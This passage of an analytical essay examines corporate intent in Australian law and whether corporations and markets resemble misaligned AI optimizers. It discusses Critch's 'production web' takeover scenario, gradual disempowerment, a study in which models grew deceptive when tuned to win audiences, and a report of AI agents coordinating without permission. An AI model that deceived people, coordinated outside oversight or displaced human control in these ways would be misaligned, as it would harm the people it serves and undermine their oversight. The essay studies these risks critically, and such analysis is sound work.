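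Enrollments then declined, and on September 7, 2015, the college removed both safeguards. It already knew what they were for, because it had recorded more than 200 complaints of misconduct by recruiters over two years. A Senate inquiry and press reports had also publicized the danger that colleges would enroll people who did not understand the debt or could not do the work.

Ashurst reports that over the next year enrollments rose about twentyfold and only about 20% of students left before the census date. The share who never finished their course rose from roughly 93% to nearly 100%. At one of the college's online campuses, about 85% of the students who stayed past the census date never opened the learning system. Bant (2024) reports in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* that the college's monthly income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December.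 Johnson Winter Slattery, another law firm, gives the revenue at issue as about $54 million.

Australia's consumer regulator sued the college for "unconscionable" conduct, which roughly means conduct so unfair that it offends conscience. The college replied that its processes were imperfect but that it had never intended recruiters to mislead anyone or sign up unsuitable people. It lost at trial, on appeal, and in the High Court, where all seven judges ruled against it.

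### What Gordon and Edelman decided

Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that systems are "inherently purposive". The college had the safeguards because it knew about the risks, so it knew what would follow when it removed them. Gordon concluded that the new enrollment system was geared to maximize profit, inevitably at the students' expense.

Justice James Edelman reached a similar conclusion in separate reasons. He accepted that the college might not have wanted unsuitable students or dishonest recruiters for their own sake, but said it had chosen them as a means to more profit. In law, a person intends the means they choose as well as the end. The regulator did not have to show that any particular person at the college had made that choice.

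Edelman's distinction also helps with the bus example. A bus company would carry as many passengers if its buses produced no emissions, but the college would have lost much of its new income without the unsuitable students, because it was being paid to enroll them. Their enrollment was therefore part of how the system worked. It was still not the college's effective objective, since the college would presumably have accepted the same money for students who wanted the courses and could finish them. The hypothesis "it wants income" would predict the college's next actions better than "it wants to harm students", although a court could find that it intended the harm.

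### How far the other judges agreed

According to Ashurst, Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot held that the college's argument about its intentions was wrong in principle, because a court can consider harm that was reasonably foreseeable even if the company did not intend it. Justices Jacqueline Gleeson and Robert Beech-Jones agreed, which made a majority of the High Court, so the college would have lost without any theory of corporate minds. In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, Bant wrote that the High Court had found that corporations think and act through their systems, which overstates how many of the judges said so.

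A year later, in the academic article *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) more cautiously called it "arguable" that Beech-Jones and Justice Simon Steward had endorsed Gordon's analysis. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, says more firmly that both supported it. Beech-Jones could have agreed with both camps without contradiction, since a company can intend a harm that was also foreseeable. So two judges clearly adopted the systems approach, and up to two more may have.

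The college was also not the hardest test of it, because one senior person knew the essential facts. Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company, Site, and became the college's acting chief executive that November. In the linked appeal, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia found him liable for knowingly taking part, then attributed his knowledge and conduct to Site, which is the traditional way to find a company's state of mind.

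An earlier case that Bant discusses is a better test, because the regulator did not claim that any officer of Empower, another training company, knew of specific misconduct by a recruiter, and the court saw no scripts telling recruiters to mislead people. But Empower had paid for some of the laptops and gift vouchers that recruiters offered, and it had put almost untrained people on commission with no process to make sure they obeyed consumer law. The trial judge found that the system showed "callous indifference" to consumer protection. The contrast was clearer still at a third company, AIPE, which dropped recruiters who brought in too few students but made no similar effort to supervise how they recruited. That difference is good evidence of what AIPE was trying to achieve.

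### Automated systems

Bant designed the model partly for companies whose software acts without anyone deciding each case. From 2015 to 2019, companies in the Australian financial group AMP used automated systems to charge dead customers for life insurance and financial advice. Bankers who appeared before a public inquiry into similar charges tended to say that they had not known, that their staff were honest, and that system errors were to blame. On Bant's account, there was no such error at AMP, because the software took regular payments as it was meant to. AMP sold life insurance, so it must have known that customers die. Bant says the lack of any effective check was arguably a decision not to care whether the charges were right. Once AMP learned of the problem and kept charging, Bant argues, the conclusion that it intended the unlawful charges was "irresistible".

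The last step is the most convincing, because it depends on how AMP responded to new information. The earlier steps are weaker, because a programmer who forgot that customers die would have written the same software as one who remembered and didn't care. Bant would put the burden on the company to show that it made a mistake. That is a reasonable rule for deciding lawsuits, since the company has the records, but it doesn't help an outsider detect the company's intention.

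A company's intentions are harder to infer from the code when its software learns. Bant would have courts examine a program's default settings and guiding parameters to find out what the company chose. The instructions in AMP's software included the harmful step. But the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated had no instruction to keep prices high, and were set only to pursue each firm's own profit. A court that read the code would learn that the firm wanted profit and had delegated its prices to a learning program. To find that the firm intended to collude, the court would also need to know what the firm had seen the program do.

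### Harms nobody foresaw

The 50 changes that Tarn adopted to raise watch time also reduced viewers' sleep by 20 minutes a night, an effect nobody had measured. Under Bant's rules, Tarn intended to run the experiments and to adopt whatever raised watch time. It is much less clear that Tarn intended the lost sleep or even knew about it, which it did not need to understand to run the system. Under Gageler and Jagot's approach, a court would ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. They distinguished the college's case from one in which a company makes a commercial judgment that involves a "mere risk" and later turns out to be wrong.

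Tarn's position would change once doctors or parents wrote to complain. If it investigated and reversed the changes responsible, the harm would look like an accident. If it kept them, a court could call Tarn reckless. If it then adopted more such changes because tired viewers were easier to keep watching, lost sleep would have become a means to increase watch time, just as the unsuitable students were a means for the college. The same design can therefore support different findings at different times. This is an advantage over inferring purpose from the design alone, but the first victims of an unforeseen harm cannot show that anyone intended it, and would have to sue for something like negligence instead.

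### Criticism and reception

The Law Commission of England and Wales considered systems intentionality during its review of corporate crime but left it out of the reform options it gave the government in 2022. Supporters of the idea disagree about which systems count as the company's own. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people who control a company, whereas Gordon included practices that develop by themselves. Bant objects that the narrower version would bring back the search for a guilty director and would let a company disown a habit it had taught and rewarded for years. Under the broader version, it is hard to say when a bad habit among ten employees becomes the company's intention. To decide this, Bant looks at whether the company trained people in the habit, paid them for it or failed to correct it.

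Judges also have to choose how broadly to describe a system. The college's system was harmless if described as "enrolling students online", but predatory if described as "enrolling students after removing the checks that protected them". Bant says the right level depends on the legal issue. That is sensible for a court, which has a particular statute to apply, but two courts applying different statutes could then find different intentions in the same company.

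Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent in order to assign blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never simply been a report on someone's mental state. They apply the same reasoning to AI systems, which can appear to act intentionally without having minds in any conventional sense. If they are right, a finding that a company intended something is not direct evidence of the company's effective objective, though the documents and testimony behind the finding may still be.

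Cheong argues that English judges have already begun to reason about systems, without saying so, in cases about whether parent companies owe a duty to people their subsidiaries harm. Bant's 2025 article makes a related proposal for Australia, that a court could find a parent company's intention in how its whole group operates, because a group often works as one coordinated system. The court would still treat each company as a separate legal person.

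Public opinion may help least in these cases. In *Ambiguous Actorhood*, Knight and Goldstein (2026) start from the idea that people hold organizations accountable because they see them as social actors. They found that when a firm's structure was fragmented, blame declined overall rather than shifting to the other entities involved. If Tarn moved its ranking engineers into one company and its advertising staff into another, the public might blame it less for burying the lectures, even if the two companies kept exchanging the same complaints and adding the same rules.

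## Whether markets and institutions are misaligned optimizers

If Tarn buried its lectures because advertisers pay little to appear beside them, its rivals have probably buried theirs too. So instead of blaming one company or its staff, some critics compare corporations, or the whole market, to the kind of AI that safety researchers warn about, which pursues a simple goal with great skill and without regard for what it destroys. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that would turn the whole planet into paperclips to make as many as possible.

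### The argument that corporations are already AIs

The comparison amounts to the following argument:

1. Corporations pursue profit, which is only a proxy for what is good for people.
2. Corporations are more capable than any individual.
3. Corporations resist attempts to correct them.
4. An artificial agent with these three features is a misaligned AI.
5. So misaligned AIs already exist, in the form of corporations.

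In a December 2017 lecture, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Their stated goals differ, from making electric cars to selling life insurance, but they all need revenue, because a company without it goes bust or gets bought. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence: agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means. Stross added that a company can replace its employees much as a body replaces its cells, and can dismiss even a chief executive who damages it.

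Stross compared a company's need for revenue with a mammal's need to breathe. The comparison weakens the argument that companies are maximizers, since mammals have to breathe but do not try to breathe as much as possible. A company might likewise need some minimum revenue and pursue other goals once it has that, as Herbert Simon thought. Stross himself said that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximizer, have several agendas, including growth and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

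*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by Ted Chiang, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang says this AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too. The people who run them are capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

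Chiang infers Facebook's real goal from the fact that it offered no paid version without advertisements. That is reasonable evidence against the claim that Facebook only wanted to connect friends, but it doesn't show whether Facebook wanted to display advertisements or wanted money and expected advertising to bring in the most. Only the second hypothesis predicts that Facebook would switch to subscriptions if they became more profitable.

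The claim that corporations resist correction is only partly true. Stross described companies that lobby, bribe officials and capture the agencies meant to regulate them. He also thought law is too slow. The European Union required websites to warn visitors about cookies only in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track people. But Stross credited regulation with making cars much safer than they were in the 1950s, when seat belts were not standard. Carmakers may have resisted some of these rules but did not prevent them.

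### Does the comparison make AI less dangerous?

Chiang concluded that warnings about superintelligent AI reveal more about technologists than about AI. He wrote that billionaires imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because they adopted that attitude themselves.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander accepted that corporations and future AIs could both be optimizers that know what people value without caring about it. Facebook's employees, for example, know that friendships outside the app matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander argued that we can't conclude from this resemblance that dangerous AI is impossible. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody takes this as evidence that such plants are impossible.

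Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism. That is true of most of the essay, and his criticisms of companies don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. But Chiang also said that technologists' fears, though probably sincere, don't necessarily reflect a real threat, and the comparison doesn't support that claim.

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Companies have made the world much richer without killing everyone, so perhaps misaligned superintelligence would be tolerable too. This argument works only if companies resemble superintelligent AI in the ways that would make it dangerous.

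### What companies can't do

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thinks it is reasonable to call a company an agent, but he thinks its intelligence is superhuman only at some tasks. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any single engineer could, because specialists can each design a part. Strategy is harder to divide among people, as when Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd cooperating over the internet.

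A company can also ask many people for ideas and choose the best. Miles models the quality of ideas as a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. On average, the best of 10 ideas scores about 131, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. The model overstates the benefit, because it assumes that colleagues think independently and that managers always recognize the best idea. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that a commentator took for a mistake and that a company of Go players would probably have rejected.

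A company can do more work at once by adding staff, but it can't react faster than the people who make its decisions. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from quality of thought, and from combining many minds. According to the introductory website AISafety.info, companies come closest to the last kind and are superintelligent only in a limited sense.

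Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, emphasizes that the people in a company have interests of their own. A company might benefit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged it would risk prison without receiving all the gains. Employees also have consciences, and even the staff of a tobacco company would balk at turning people into paperclips. A paperclip maximizer could avoid these problems by running many copies of itself that all wanted the same thing.

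Consciences do not prevent lesser harms. Captain Cook College, the Australian training company, found enough people willing to keep enrolling students who never opened its learning system. *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them* suggests that decent people go along with such things because in a large bureaucracy they can tell themselves they are following the rules, and because specialization can keep them from ever meeting the people they harm. The essay goes too far in claiming that competition eliminates any expanding company with a shred of humanity. Dutta and Radner's model shows that competition need not even favor firms that maximize profit.

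The weakest part of the argument for calling corporations misaligned AIs is therefore the idea that they are generally superhuman. They are superhuman at work that many people can share, and law and conscience restrain them to some extent. But these limits exist because companies are made up of people. Miles set aside companies' use of AI to keep the comparison simple. A company that handed its decisions to software could become faster and more unified, and would have fewer employees who might refuse an order.

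### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander had made a similar comparison for whole societies. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem about Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. Ginsberg's answer is Moloch, which Alexander finds powerful although nobody believes it literally. In a passage quoted in *Notes From Moloch*, he explains that thinking of the system as an agent shows how much it "isn't an agent". His examples include overfishing and other situations in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off.

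Suppose that Tarn and nine rivals each make $100 million a year, and that each could let its app keep playing videos all night. Doing so costs $5 million in computing but takes $2 million in advertising from each of the other nine. A platform therefore gains

9 × 2 − 5 = $13 million

by playing all night, whatever its rivals do. Once all ten do it, each has taken $18 million from the others and lost $18 million to them, so each makes only $95 million. The owners are poorer and the viewers are tired. Yet if Tarn's board had a change of heart and stopped at midnight, its profit would fall to $82 million and the other nine platforms would carry on.

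Profit has fallen, so this market isn't maximizing it. As with the commuters who crowd onto the narrow road, one can still write down a function that rises with every selfish choice. Here that function is the number of platforms that play all night. Calling that number Moloch's goal would be misleading, because whether selfish choices raise it depends on the prices. If computing cost $20 million, each platform would lose $2 million by playing all night, and they would all stop.

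Societies also escape from such traps more often than the image of Moloch as a god suggests. Some scientists benefited from poor statistical methods, but others cooperated to expose them. Few governments seize most of their citizens' wealth, even though many give favors to companies. Anyone who invokes Moloch to explain bad outcomes should also be able to say when people will cooperate.

Batu El and James Zou borrowed the name Moloch for *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), an experiment in which language models became more deceptive when tuned to win over simulated audiences. This can happen without anyone asking for deception. If exaggerated advertisements sell slightly better than accurate ones, a model that learns from successful advertisements will learn to exaggerate.

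However, the experiment leaves out some of what keeps real sellers honest, because a simulated customer doesn't take a disappointing product home or warn friends about the seller. It is also unclear how much competition contributed to the exaggeration. A model with no rivals might learn to exaggerate too if it were trained to please the same audience. Comparing models trained with and without rivals would help separate the effect of competition from that of using approval as a proxy.

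### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives a more precise account of systems like the ten platforms. It describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whoever carries out the steps. Its example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to divert that person.

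Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Technology companies develop software that analyzes a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mostly with one another. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

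At first people benefit, because goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies harm consumers. But the directors no longer understand what their companies are doing, and by the time everyone realizes that the companies are not preserving human life, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

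In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the original, companies abandon banks for digital currencies. The ending is the same in each, because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch calls this pressure a control loop and compares two ways of intervening. One is to give every company and AI system a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and the other is to reduce the pressure to compete. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

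The three versions illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since Critch wrote all the endings. He also advises against treating such a process as an agent, and the causal test for agents helps explain why that seems right. If governments paid companies to use less land and water, the same competition would favor restraint. "Production" describes what competition rewards in the story, and the process would not keep pursuing it if the rewards changed.

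Critch does not think all such processes are harmful. He mentions organizations whose routines keep dangerous work safe even as their staff change, and a proposal for a market in which private regulators compete to control AI risks.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked why the shareholders in Critch's story do so badly. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the company would still automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then spend the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as it had to build factories. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would warn the board.

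Christiano also thought that companies could serve people without falling far behind. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that investor's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by even less. It ends up at

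10,000^(0.95/0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

of its original size, a loss of less than a third.

Critch answered that boards would loosen their control gradually. At first the AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop consulting it. The AI may warn that it will then serve the directors' wishes less well, but they accept this because their rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch sees this failure to bargain as the main problem, and he would rather see new researchers work on cooperation than on making each AI obey its owner.

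Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. A tiny loss of alignment at each step could add up to a complete loss, just as multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. This holds if nobody corrects the errors along the way, an assumption Christiano disputed. He said that an AI which keeps its owners satisfied with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a central example of a misaligned AI. If he is right, Critch's story still depends on the ordinary alignment problem.

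They also disagreed about why heartless organizations would win. Critch imagined a culture in which one faction cares only about power and efficiency. Its success leads a rival culture to develop a similar faction, and the two factions then cooperate better with each other than the two cultures do. Christiano asked why the faction would have an advantage, since people who care about human flourishing can invest too. He also doubted that the factions would cooperate. An American company that gave its manufacturing secrets to a Chinese competitor would lose money, so competition should select against such sharing.

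Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange, pointed out that a few governments could stop the process. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction, and their AI advisers, if honest, would tell them what was coming. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or higher, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single AI power.

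Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about extinction, because extinction would require nearly every owner and government to miss or ignore a danger that their own AI could explain to them. But Critch is right that systems which each serve their owners can still produce a result that all the owners dislike. The ten platforms do this without any AI. Christiano's reply also offers the most to people who own shares. Someone who lives on wages could lose their income even if every company served its shareholders perfectly.

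### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the systems that run society through many small steps, without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. Companies and states now need people to do their work, and bureaucracies can take only actions that their staff can think of and are willing to carry out. As AI takes over the work, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want, and ordinary incentives could then be enough to reduce people's influence.

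Some critics reply that the dangerous step comes when AI systems break free of the law and other human constraints, which is the loss of control that researchers already worry about. But people could lose power even if every AI obeyed its owner. A government that got its revenue from automated companies and used robots as police would no longer need its citizens to work, pay taxes or enforce its orders, so they could not put pressure on it by striking or refusing to serve. Making the robots more obedient would weaken the citizens further.

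*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two scenarios of this kind, including one by Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. The assumption is important because a slow process gives people time to respond. Workers who are losing their jobs could still vote to slow automation or to claim a share of its profits. A convincing version of the scenario has to explain why they would fail to do so before their votes stopped mattering.

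None of this requires an optimizer. An institution can stop serving people because it no longer needs them, just as a road falls into disrepair when nobody maintains it. Showing that an institution is steering away from human interests would require evidence that it undoes attempts to bring it back. Tarn did something like this when it demoted the lectures after demoting the rain recordings, though it was trying to protect its revenue, not to harm its viewers.

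### Organizations made of AI agents

AI agents can also organize themselves in ways nobody planned. In August 2026, the evaluation organization METR reported that many AI agents meant to work separately had coordinated without permission. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) considers what sort of collective they formed.

The agents developed shared conventions and divided up roles. Projects continued after the agents coordinating them were gone. Agents also treated the collective's demands as reasons to act, even when this somewhat hindered their own tasks. Grinbaum concludes that the collective had authority over its members, in the sense that they often did what it required, but he does not mean that this authority was legitimate. He also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its behavior.

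Grinbaum stops short of calling the collective a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing and it had no unified procedure for making decisions, which are serious gaps by List and Pettit's standards. But the collective was more organized than Pettit's human chain on the beach, because its roles outlasted the agents that filled them.

Grinbaum argues that an agent's original task doesn't fully explain what it did, because commitments made by other agents also influenced it. This is a good reason to study the group, but it doesn't make the group an agent. A queue isn't an agent either, even though each person's behavior in it depends on everyone else. Journalists described the group as a "hive mind". Grinbaum thinks people describe groups this way because the full record is too long for anyone to read, so they retell it as a story with a single protagonist.

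An experiment could provide better evidence than the story. Researchers could give a single AI agent and a group of agents the same task in a closed simulation, then change which outcome the task rewards. If the group changed course as a single agent would, even after the researchers replaced its coordinators, it would make sense to model it as one agent. If some members switched while others kept following the old conventions, it would be more accurate to describe the group as a set of habits and local agreements.

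### What each diagnosis recommends

Suppose a government wants Tarn and its nine rivals to stop playing videos at midnight. Persuading one board would be enough to change one platform if its founder controls the votes and can accept the lower profit, but it would achieve little across the industry. A tax of more than $13 million on each platform that plays all night would make all ten stop, even if no board changed its mind. An agreement among the platforms would have the same effect and would raise each one's profit from $95 million to $100 million, but they might need the government's permission to make it.

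Each proposal in the table follows from a different view of what causes the harm. The table includes training the ranking software differently because that is the closest equivalent to Christiano's proposal to make AI systems do what their owners want.

| Diagnosis | What to change | Remedy for the ten platforms | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies don't question their aims (Chiang) | The company's goal | Boards make viewers' sleep one of their aims | A board that acts alone loses $13 million a year |
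| AI systems don't do what their owners want (Christiano) | The software's goal | Engineers train the ranking software to follow the owners' wishes | The owners want the overnight revenue |
| Companies respond to rewards and penalties (*Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them*) | The incentives | The government taxes overnight play | Platforms weaken the tax by lobbying |
| Competition produces the harm whoever is in charge (Critch) | The selection pressure | All ten platforms agree to stop together | A new rival stays outside the agreement |
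| Institutions stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues) | The decision procedure | A panel of viewers can veto changes to the app | Platforms bypass the panel because it slows them down |
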